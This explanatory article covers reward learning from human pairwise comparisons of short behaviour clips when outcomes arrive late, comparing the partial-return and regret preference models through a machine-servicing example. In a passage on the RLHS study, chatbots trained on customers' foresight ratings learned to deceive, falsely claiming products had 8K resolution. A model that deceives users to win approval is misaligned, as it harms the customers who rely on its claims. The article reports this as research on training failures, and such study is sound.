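# Reward learning from pairwise comparisons when outcomes arrive long after decisions

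## Comparing short clips, and three kinds of delay

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Someone has to define that reward. Many games have a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want done do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a hand-written formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its author wanted.

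Reward learning from pairwise comparisons replaces the formula with people's choices. A judge watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour (called "segments" in the technical literature) and picks the better one. In the classic experiments, each clip lasts a second or two. Engineers then fit a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to each step of behaviour, so that its numbers match the judges' choices as closely as possible. The agent trains on those numbers. Many actions have consequences that take far longer to appear, and it is not obvious that a model fitted to choices between such short clips can rank those actions correctly.

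### A machine that needs servicing

Suppose an agent looks after a machine for an episode (one complete run) of 100 steps. At step 0 it can service the machine, for a reward of −1, or leave it alone, for a reward of 0. An unserviced machine breaks at step 20, for a reward of −10. All other rewards are 0.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard vocabulary for problems of this kind. The state is a description of the situation, and it has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For the machine that means whether servicing took place and how many steps have gone by. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state; here only two policies exist, servicing and skipping. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole episode, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later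 ones:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), servicing returns −1 and skipping returns −10. Discounting narrows the gap and can reverse it. At γ = 0.99, the breakdown counts for −8.2 when the agent decides at step 0. The two policies tie at about γ = 0.89, and below that skipping wins, because a loss of 10 twenty steps away counts for less than a loss of 1 now. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters to the agent, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. A low discount factor can therefore cause neglect even if the judges do nothing to encourage it. The sums below are undiscounted unless otherwise noted.

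The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. At step 1 the serviced machine has value 0 and the neglected one has value −10, although both will earn the same rewards for the next nineteen steps. An action's score is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, which is −1 + 0 = −1 for servicing and 0 − 10 = −10 for skipping. The advantage of an action is its score minus the score of the best action available in that state, so servicing has an advantage of 0 and skipping has an advantage of −9.

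### From choices to scores

A judge's choice is not a number, so the method needs a preference model: an assumed rule that turns the scores of two clips into the probability that the judge picks one of them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, whose history and statistics Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. If clip A has score $u_A$ and clip B has score $u_B$, then

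$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The model also gives each item a single score, so its predictions must follow one consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example it cannot represent, because paper would need a higher score than rock, scissors a higher score than paper, and rock a higher score than scissors.

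Applying the rule to behaviour requires a score for each clip. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the predicted rewards at the steps inside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this sum the partial return, because it leaves out whatever happens after the last frame.

Suppose a judge compares the first five steps of two episodes, one where the agent serviced the machine and one where it skipped servicing. The partial returns are −1 and 0, respectively. A judge who counts only the rewards in the clips prefers skipping with probability logistic(1) = 0.73. Comparing the full episodes by the same rule, the judge would prefer servicing with probability logistic(9), which is above 0.999. The figure of 0.73 depends on the units, and doubling all the rewards raises it to 0.88. Knox and colleagues leave out a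 separate parameter for the judge's randomness because rescaling the rewards has the same effect. But whatever the units, a judge who sees only the five-step clips is more likely to prefer skipping.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices actually observed come out as probable as possible. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \text{ preferred to } 1) \,\right]$$

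where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the judge picked clip 1, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; a tie sets both to one half. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.73 for skipping. A label that favours skipping adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss, and a label that favours servicing adds 1.31, so confident mistakes are expensive. If a hundred judges label this pair and 73 choose skipping, the loss is lowest when the two clip scores differ by log(73/27), or very nearly 1. That is the true difference in reward over the first five steps. The judges made no error and neither did the fit. Trouble starts only if someone reads the result as advice about servicing machines.

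### The training loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side, each feeding the next:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips out of the resulting episodes and sends them to a person, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or that the two are impossible to compare. The last kind of answer goes in the bin.
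3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the new version goes back to the first process.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the simulated robotics tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and about 1.7 seconds in the Atari games (25 steps). Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Short clips let Christiano and colleagues gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query.

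Several adjustments to the basic method helped. The team trained several reward models instead of one and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the right answer is. In the machine example, this assumption lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is larger for lopsided pairs. If one clip shows the breakdown and nothing happens in the other, the gap is 10, and the predicted probability is 0.95 instead of the plain formula's value of almost 1.

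With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder and results were mixed, though on some games the learned reward worked as well as the real one or better. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

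For late consequences, the written instructions to the contractors matter as much as these results. The robotics sheet includes the sentence "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The Atari sheet has nearly the same sentence and adds that judges should not worry about how the agent got into its situation. Under these rules, a conscientious contractor who saw the two machine clips would choose skipping, even if they knew what happens to neglected machines. The instructions make the partial-return assumption more nearly true, but only by requiring judges to set aside what they know about the future. The reinforcement learning algorithms in the first process accounted for later consequences instead, using discount factors of 0.995 for robotics and 0.99 for Atari. With either factor, a loss of 10 twenty steps away keeps more than four fifths of its weight.

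Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places the 2017 paper at the end of a first period concerned with control problems and games, before the method moved to language models and became famous with ChatGPT. The method is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages, alongside methods that check answers automatically. With language models, the judge compares two complete responses to the same prompt, the reward model gives each response one number, and there is normally no next state and no discounting. The older loop is still used in robotics, sometimes with a new kind of judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compares scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task, and Bradley–Terry is still one of the two ways of turning its answers into a reward.

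### Three delays

"Delayed feedback" can mean at least three different things in this setting, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the first case, the consequence falls after the clip ends. The episode may be over and fully recorded, including the breakdown at step 20, but the judge has seen only steps 0 to 4. Someone could give the judge the missing information by cutting a longer clip or adding a note about the outcome. A skipping episode of 100 steps contains 96 overlapping five-step clips. One of them shows the decision, five show the breakdown, and none shows both.

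In the second case, the consequence comes after the judge has answered. If the machine is real and the judge gives an opinion at step 5, step 20 has not happened yet, so no way of cutting the recording can show it. The judge has to predict, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what goes wrong when the system being judged can influence the prediction. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out whether the purchase was any good. Satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell. One chatbot learned to claim that two products had the 8K resolution the customer required when neither did. Liang and colleagues call such judgments foresight, and call judgments made after the outcome hindsight. The customers in training were language models, but Liang and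 colleagues also ran an online study with human users, in which training on hindsight judgments improved both real benefit and satisfaction.

With language models, the first two delays tend to occur together. The judge rates the response after it ends but before anyone acts on the advice, so even a judge who reads the whole response sees none of the consequences.

In the third case, the label itself reaches the learner late. The judge may have seen everything and answered correctly, but the answer sits in a queue for a week while the agent keeps training. If the agent skips servicing in fifty episodes before the correction arrives, it loses 9 in each, or 450 in all. By then, the label may also describe behaviour that the agent has abandoned.

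Some of this delay is deliberate. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent need not wait for the human, because stopping for every answer would make a method too slow to use. The 2017 experiments ran this way, with contractors working at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game and made them less useful. They also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, an extreme case of relying on labels about outdated behaviour. In Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley over and over. Labels delayed by a few days would presumably do less harm, but the experiment did not measure that.

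Fixing one kind of delay can also make another worse. The obvious fix for the second is to wait until step 20 before asking the judge, but each step of waiting adds to the third.

### Ranking outcomes and ranking actions

A reward function ranks outcomes by scoring what happens at a step or over a run of steps. A value or advantage function ranks actions, because it also counts what the action will lead to. In the machine example, skipping has the higher reward at step 0 (0 versus −1), but servicing has the higher advantage (0 versus −9).

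A correct reward model can therefore support either decision, depending on how the agent uses it. Suppose judges have compared clips from all over the episode, including some that show the breakdown, and the model has learned −1 for servicing, −10 for breaking and 0 for everything else. An agent that picks the action with the higher immediate reward will skip servicing, but one that maximises the sum of the same rewards over 100 steps will service the machine. Reinforcement learning estimates values from rewards, so the −10 at step 20 affects the decision at step 0 without any judge having to connect the two events.

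The weakness of this division of labour is that the comparisons constrain the sums over clips, while the agent trains on the numbers for single steps. The model fits the opening pair of clips equally well whether it puts −1 on the act of servicing or −0.2 on each of the five steps. Only other comparisons, or luck in how the network generalises, can decide between the two. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch between how the model learns and how the agent uses it can lead to worse policies. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, say it badly degrades credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit or blame. Their method updates the policy with advantages for whole segments, and it beat existing preference-based methods on simulated robot tasks.

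The division also assumes that judges follow the 2017 instructions. A mechanic who watches the two opening clips may well choose servicing, because they know what is coming. The label then reflects the quality of a decision, and a model fitted to many such labels will contain something closer to advantages than to rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Partial return treats every preference as one about outcomes, while an alternative based on regret, the negative of advantage summed over the clip, can also cover preferences about decisions. In either case, the database records only the two clips and which one the judge preferred, not whether the judge was scoring five steps or a hundred.

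## When clips scored by their own rewards are enough

Short clips can be enough to train an agent that takes much later consequences into account if every judge scores only the five steps in each clip and several other conditions hold.

The assumption has an exact form. A clip σ of n steps is a sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_{n-1}, s_n$, without any rewards. The partial-return model supposes that the judge nevertheless has a reward function r in mind and adds it up over each clip:

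$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left( \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s^1_t, a^1_t, s^1_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s^2_t, a^2_t, s^2_{t+1}) \right)$$

Each step's reward depends on that step alone, and all steps count equally. Engineers fit an estimate $\hat r$ to the labels, and the agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, \hat r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \right]$$

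over an episode of T steps. The clip length n appears in the first formula but not in the second. Judges compare five steps at a time, and the agent adds up a hundred.

Engineers still use this approach. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of clips from a simulated off-road robot, fitted a per-step reward to these comparisons, and added it to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, up from 67.5% with the hand-written reward alone. Some versions of their method also penalise large rewards and sharp changes between neighbouring steps, because comparing clips by their summed rewards doesn't determine the reward at each step. These penalties seem reasonable for steering round obstacles, but for the machine they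 would push the fitted rewards away from the correct ones, which are −10 at a single step and zero at the steps around it.

### How a late cost reaches an early decision

The machine has three kinds of step: servicing, breaking, and quiet steps in which nothing happens. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so we can set the score for quiet steps to 0. Servicing then scores near −1, as it did in the comparison of the two opening clips. A quiet clip loses to a clip that contains the breakdown only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred such labels will almost certainly all favor the quiet clip, and a breakdown score of −8 or −15 fits them about as well as −10.

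That imprecision doesn't matter here because, without discounting, servicing is the better policy as long as the model scores a breakdown below a service. Judges comparing the two kinds of clip directly will get the order wrong in about one of every 8,000 comparisons.

The agent does the rest by working out each state's value from the next one:

$$V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$$

A neglected machine is therefore worth −10 just before it breaks. One step earlier, the reward is 0 and the next state is worth −10, so the value is again −10. Repeating this calculation back to step 0 gives −10 there too, which outweighs the cost of servicing.

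A planner with a model of the machine can do this in one backward pass, but an agent learning from experience takes longer. Temporal-difference learning moves each state's estimated value towards the reward plus the current estimate for the next state, so the penalty moves back about one step per episode. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its target, the agent has to neglect the machine about 160 times before skipping scores below −1. Monte Carlo learning moves the estimate towards the whole episode's return, and at the same learning rate it needs two episodes.

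The machine is an easy case for Monte Carlo learning because nothing in it is random. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that delay hurts both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. The number of temporal-difference updates can grow exponentially with the delay, and Monte Carlo estimates become noisy because each return also includes the rewards from everything else that happened in the episode.

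### Four conditions, and how each can fail

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. Some of the compared clips contain the late event.
2. The judge can see the event, and the reward model's input records it.
3. The reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, as the reward model receives them.
4. The agent maximises reward over a horizon long enough to reach the event.

**The event is missing from the clips.** Only 5 of the 96 clips in an episode where the agent skips service show the breakdown. A random pair of clips from such episodes therefore includes at least one breakdown about 10% of the time, or 5% if the agent services the machine in half of its episodes. At 5%, a hundred comparisons will almost certainly include a breakdown, but twenty will include none about a third of the time. If only one neglected machine in a hundred breaks, only about one comparison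 in a thousand will include a breakdown, even when every clip comes from a neglected machine.

Clips that systematically leave out breakdowns are a bigger danger than random sampling. This can happen if the engineers cut every clip from the first 20 steps, stop training episodes at step 15, or use logs from an owner who always services the machine. The reward model can then fit every label perfectly and still score a breakdown at 0, or at some arbitrary number because the input is unfamiliar. If the score is 0, the agent calculates a return of 0 for skipping service and −1 for servicing, so it skips. The 2017 training loop partly fixes this, because an agent that skips will cause breakdowns, which can then appear in the next batch of clips. But the agent has to break some machines first, and its episodes must run past step 20.

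A judge who compares whole episodes has access to every recorded event. But this makes credit assignment harder, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges, because one label covers a hundred steps.

**The judge or the model cannot detect the event.** Suppose the only sign of the breakdown is a noise. If the clips have no sound, the judge calls a breakdown clip and a quiet clip a tie, and the model learns to give breakdowns no penalty. If the judge hears the noise but the model receives only camera images, the labels favour the quiet clip, but the two clips look the same to the model, so it predicts 0.5 however many labels it gets. An engineer can notice this second failure by comparing the labels, which all favour the quiet clip, with the predictions, which stay at 0.5. The same comparison won't reveal the first failure, because the labels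 and predictions agree.

**The reward depends on hidden history.** In a variant of the example, the machine never visibly breaks. At step 20 it ships a sealed batch of parts, which are faulty if nobody serviced the machine, and a faulty batch lowers the true reward by 10. Good and faulty batches look the same from outside, and the model's input shows only the current scene, so the model must give both the same score, x. Skipping service returns x and servicing returns x − 1, so skipping scores 1 higher whatever x is. Adding the service record to the state can fix this if someone knows that it matters, but adding more labels can't. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most work in the field assumes a reward that depends on the current state and action.

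**The horizon is too short.** Nayak and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9, which reduces the loss from a breakdown at step 20 to 1.2 at step 0. Servicing costs 1, so it is better than skipping by 0.2. If the machine broke at step 22 instead, the discounted loss would be 0.98 and skipping would be better. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) objects more generally that discounting gives more credit to actions close to the reward, whether or not they affected it. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead would also choose skipping, because it would count the cost of servicing but not the breakdown.

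### Maximising the reward one step at a time

An agent with the shortest horizon, a single step, skips the service even if the reward model is entirely correct. Language-model training often has this horizon, because the episode ends as soon as the reward model has scored the response. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss this as a bandit problem, in which each choice is rewarded at once and has no effect on the next. Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known language-model applications the clip is one step long. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, and the discount factor drops out of the preference formula, so the labels contain no information about how far ahead the agent should look.

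Suppose the owner asks a chatbot whether to service the machine, and the chatbot advises leaving it alone because it is running well. A judge who scores only the immediate reward approves, since the advice saves 1 today. The reward model may also correctly give −10 to a later conversation in which the owner reports a breakdown. But no training episode includes both the advice and that report, so training cannot attribute the −10 to the advice.

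Treating the response as the end of the episode does no harm if the response has no later effects that anyone cares about. When the response is advice, engineers could extend the training episodes until the consequences appear, so that the original argument applies again. They could also ask judges to include expected consequences in their scores, but then the labels would no longer follow the partial-return model.

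### Reward models with memory

In the sealed-batch example, an engineer who knows about the service record can add it to the state. But often nobody knows in advance what the reward depends on, and several research groups have built reward models that learn which past information to keep.

The technical name for a reward that depends only on the current state and action is Markovian. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop that assumption by adding a hidden state h, which the model updates at every step:

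$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward at step } t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

An LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a vector of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next, learns both functions. In one test task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the recorded state contains only its position. A model without memory predicted the returns with a mean squared error of 7.8. The LSTM design that did best on average across the tasks had an error of 0.39, and its hidden states formed separate groups for having the key and not having it.

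The agent needs the memory as well. Early and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when they received the true rewards but not the hidden information, so their system gives the agent the hidden state along with the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that if the reward depends on history, the best policy may depend on it too. In these experiments, a program supplied the exact return of each episode, without any comparisons. The results are good evidence that an LSTM can recover a hidden key from returns, but they don't show how well it would learn from people's choices.

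Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use people's choices. They replaced the plain sum over a clip with a weighted one:

$$\text{score of a clip} = \sum_t w_t \, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on its own step, the model reduces to the partial-return model. Kim and colleagues added the weights because people react strongly to remarkable moments. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the steps in order, and a further layer produces the rewards and weights. The agent trains on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, and the network computes $\hat r_t$ from the most recent steps.

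The researchers labelled the clips themselves, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, and trained agents on four different rewards. The average scores were:

| Tasks | Model without memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

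The best evidence for the new design is that it beat the model without memory in all four mazes. Most of the gap in walking and hopping comes from one dataset, where the model without memory scored 12 and the transformer 85. On the robot arm, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to turn two backflips in a single jump. The reward for this trick has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed, and an agent with a reward model without memory failed to learn it.

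Later work has kept the transformer and changed the parts around it. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine four specialised scoring modules, because annotators apply different criteria and a single model averages them. Their method had the best average in each of three groups of tasks, although no method was best on every task. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton, a small hand-built diagram that tracks which subtasks the agent has completed. The paper proves that an agent trained on these comparisons ends up close to the best policy if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. For the sealed batch, an automaton with two states, serviced and not serviced, would be enough.

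A reward model with memory can learn only the connections that its training clips contain. A five-step clip that ends with the shipment at step 20 leaves out the service at step 0. To include both, the clips would have to be at least 21 steps long, and the judge would have to watch every step. Memory also doesn't help when the outcome comes after the clip ends. If judges score the two opening clips by partial return, a Preference Transformer fitted to their labels will rank skipping above servicing, just as a memoryless model would.

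### Moving the reward to the decision

Return redistribution helps with a different problem, which is that the penalty at step 20 propagates slowly back to step 0. It moves reward from the step where it arrives to the step that caused it, without changing any episode's total.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce their method, RUDDER, with a pocket-watch business. The owner has to decide whether repairing a certain brand pays off, but some of the costs come only with delivery. If the owner knew the average delivery cost, they could add it to the repair cost and make the decision on the spot. RUDDER learns to do the same from finished episodes. An LSTM reads an episode step by step and predicts the return of the whole episode at each one. The new reward is the change in that prediction:

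$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}, \qquad \hat G_{-1} = 0$$

In the machine example, a well-trained network predicts −10 as soon as the agent skips the service. The prediction doesn't change after that, so the breakdown gets a new reward of 0. Servicing gets −1 at step 0. The totals are still −10 and −1, but now even an agent that maximises only its immediate reward will service the machine. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged even when the predictions are imperfect, because an extra reward at the end makes up any difference in the total.

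RUDDER's practical gains depend on the delay. It did better than a standard algorithm on 29 of 52 Atari games and worse on the other 23, with its clearest advantage on games where rewards come late. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) tested it on a version of the watch problem in which the first decision determines a return 50 steps later. RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while Selvakumar's own method took 1,532. That method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and credits only the decisions that affect those parts. The test is practical when the state consists of a few fully visible numbers, but Selvakumar had to replace it with a rule of thumb for a language-model agent.

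*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies redistribution within a single response. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before a program checks its final answer, and the usual training method spreads the reward evenly over all of them. RREDCoT gives more reward to passages that raise the model's own probability of producing the known answer and solution. It scored higher than the usual method on four of five mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students (90.8% to 85.0%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (58.3% to 60.0%). The AIME has 30 questions, so these gaps amount to two questions at most. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and the method needs a known solution to compare against.

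Redistribution solves only part of the problem, because its network must train on completed episodes with known returns. Reward learning starts without returns, so engineers would have to calculate them by adding up the learned reward over each finished episode. If the reward model scores breakdowns at 0 because no clip showed one, the redistributed reward for skipping is also 0. Redistribution also can't be used at step 5 while a real machine is still running, because the episode hasn't finished.

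## When judges score decisions instead of outcomes

When a mechanic who knows what will happen later picks the servicing clip, the partial-return model can only treat that choice as a mistake. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed a preference model that predicts this choice. It assumes that judges compare clips by their regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Regret includes losses that occur long after the clip ends.

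### How regret brings the future into a clip

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state s under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The action's advantage is then $Q^* - V^*$, and regret adds up the advantages in a clip and reverses the sign:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

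$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left( \text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) \right)$$

If nothing in the environment is random, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so step t contributes $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. In the sum over the clip, the value of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These values cancel, which leaves

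$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t - V^*(s_n)$$

The start value is the most the agent could have earned from the first frame onwards, and the end value is the most it can still earn after the last. Four clips of the machine give these figures:

| Clip | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing, steps 0–4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipping, steps 0–4 | −1 | 0 | −10 | 9 |
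| Neglected machine runs quietly, steps 10–14 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Neglected machine breaks, steps 18–22 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

A judge who scores clips by regret prefers the servicing clip to the skipping clip with probability logistic(9), or more than 0.999. Comparing whole episodes by their returns gave the same probability, so a judge's preference between five-step clips can reflect the full loss of reward from a breakdown that the clips don't show.

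The same judge calls the two lower rows a tie, even though one of them shows the machine breaking. By step 18 no action can save the machine, so that clip contains no decision to blame. All the regret comes from the decision at step 0, so only the first of the 96 clips in a skipping episode has any.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the model with a car. In one clip, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash turns away and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first clip has a start value of 0, a partial return of 0 and an end value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second has a start value of −1, because a scrape was the best result still available, and its regret is 0. Judged by partial return, the first clip is better, because it ends before the car hits anything.

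When events are random, the short formula no longer matches the definition. Suppose only 5% of neglected machines break and nobody can tell which until step 20. Skipping the service is then the right decision, because it costs 0.5 on average and servicing costs 1. If the owner skips and the machine happens to break, the definition assigns no regret to the episode, but the short formula assigns 9.5 to the clip of the breakdown. Knox and colleagues use the definition with $Q^*$, so a sound decision always has zero regret, and a poor one, such as buying a lottery ticket, still counts as poor if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they have been trained and what question they see in the interface.

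### The delivery study

To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and showed them three-move clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The episode ends when the van reaches its destination (+50) or hits a sheep (−50).

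Subjects learned the rewards as sums of money, practised on small maps and drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 participants who did poorly on a comprehension survey and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences.

Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. On held-out choices, the cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The typical probability assigned to the actual choice was just over 0.56 under the regret model and about 0.54 under partial return, so both models describe only roughly how people choose.

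The more direct evidence that late consequences affect judges' choices comes from pairs with a fixed difference in partial return. If judges cared only about the rewards in the clips, nothing else about these pairs should affect their choices. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs that differed by 1 and pairs that differed by 2. In both groups, choices still correlated (at about 0.3) with how much the value of the van's position rose or fell between the first and last frames.

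They also fitted a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. The weights on the start value, the partial return and the end value would be 0, 1 and 0 if people judged purely by partial return, and −1, 1 and 1 if they judged purely by regret. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave where the van ended up almost as much weight as the rewards they had just watched, and where it started only about half as much. In the opening pair of machine clips, both clips have the same start value, so it cancels. A judge with the unscaled fitted weights would prefer servicing about 95% of the time.

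Next, Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the choices, dividing the data into equal parts to see how many labels each model needed. With 181 or more preferences per part, both the regret and partial return models always led to near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Some of the data came from a second batch, chosen to make up for the partial return model's weaknesses and including pairs in which one clip ends early. The researchers collected this batch because the partial return model had produced policies worse than random driving from the first batch alone.

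Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that the best move was hard to work out from most cells, which makes the regret model's lead more impressive. But these judges still had better foresight than most. They knew every reward, had driven the map themselves, and could see on the screen everything that could affect the van, including the destination and the sheep.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

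Fitting the regret model takes a lot of computation, because every change to the candidate reward function can change the best policy and therefore all the values in the formula. For the delivery task, the 2022 study reduced this work by computing the best policies for 70 other reward functions in advance and using them to approximate the values. That is practical on a small grid, but most engineers fit the partial-return model instead. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues examine what that model learns if the judges were actually scoring decisions.

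Both preference models assign each step a number, g, and compare two clips by their sums of g. If the judges follow regret, the g that fits best is the advantage function, even though the engineers call it a reward function. In the machine example, the advantage is −9 for skipping and 0 for everything else, including the breakdown.

Using these numbers as rewards in a reinforcement learning algorithm leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and no action has more, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total. A policy that always takes the best action collects exactly 0. Every state therefore has a value of 0 under the new reward when the agent acts as well as it can. Looking ahead then adds nothing to the choice between actions, and the best action is the one with the highest immediate score, whatever the discount factor. Knox and colleagues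 prove this for any reward function whose maximum in every state is 0.

An agent that looks only one step ahead will now service the machine. It also learns faster, because the penalty no longer has to move back from step 20. Knox and colleagues also found faster learning in 100 small grid worlds, where Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, needed less experience with the fitted advantages than with the true reward.

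Short clips may have worked on long tasks partly because the judges had already traced the later loss back to the decision. Alternatively, the judges may have scored only what they saw, and the learning algorithm carried the losses back. A good final policy is consistent with both explanations, but for the machine, an engineer could tell them apart by checking whether the fitted penalty is −10 at the breakdown or −9 at the decision to skip. In the 2017 experiments, contractors were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip, so the first explanation applies there only to the extent that they disobeyed.

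### Small errors that add up

Fitted advantages are never exact, and an agent that adds up the scores also adds up their errors. Suppose the model gives each quiet step of a neglected machine 0.1 instead of 0, and its score for the breakdown is also 0.1 too high. Over the 99 steps after the decision, the errors add up to 9.9, which outweighs the −9 for skipping, so the agent skips. The error is hard to spot in the labels because it shifts the score of a five-step clip by only 0.5. That changes the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.62, a difference that would take dozens of comparisons to notice. An agent that picks the higher score at step 0 isn't affected.

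In tasks without a fixed length, such errors can stop the agent from ever finishing. Knox and colleagues define a loop as behaviour that starts and ends in the same state, such as driving the van back and forth between two cells. If the errors give some loop a positive total, an undiscounted agent does best by repeating it forever. Reaching the destination adds nothing to its total, because a correct delivery has an advantage of 0, like any other correct move. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

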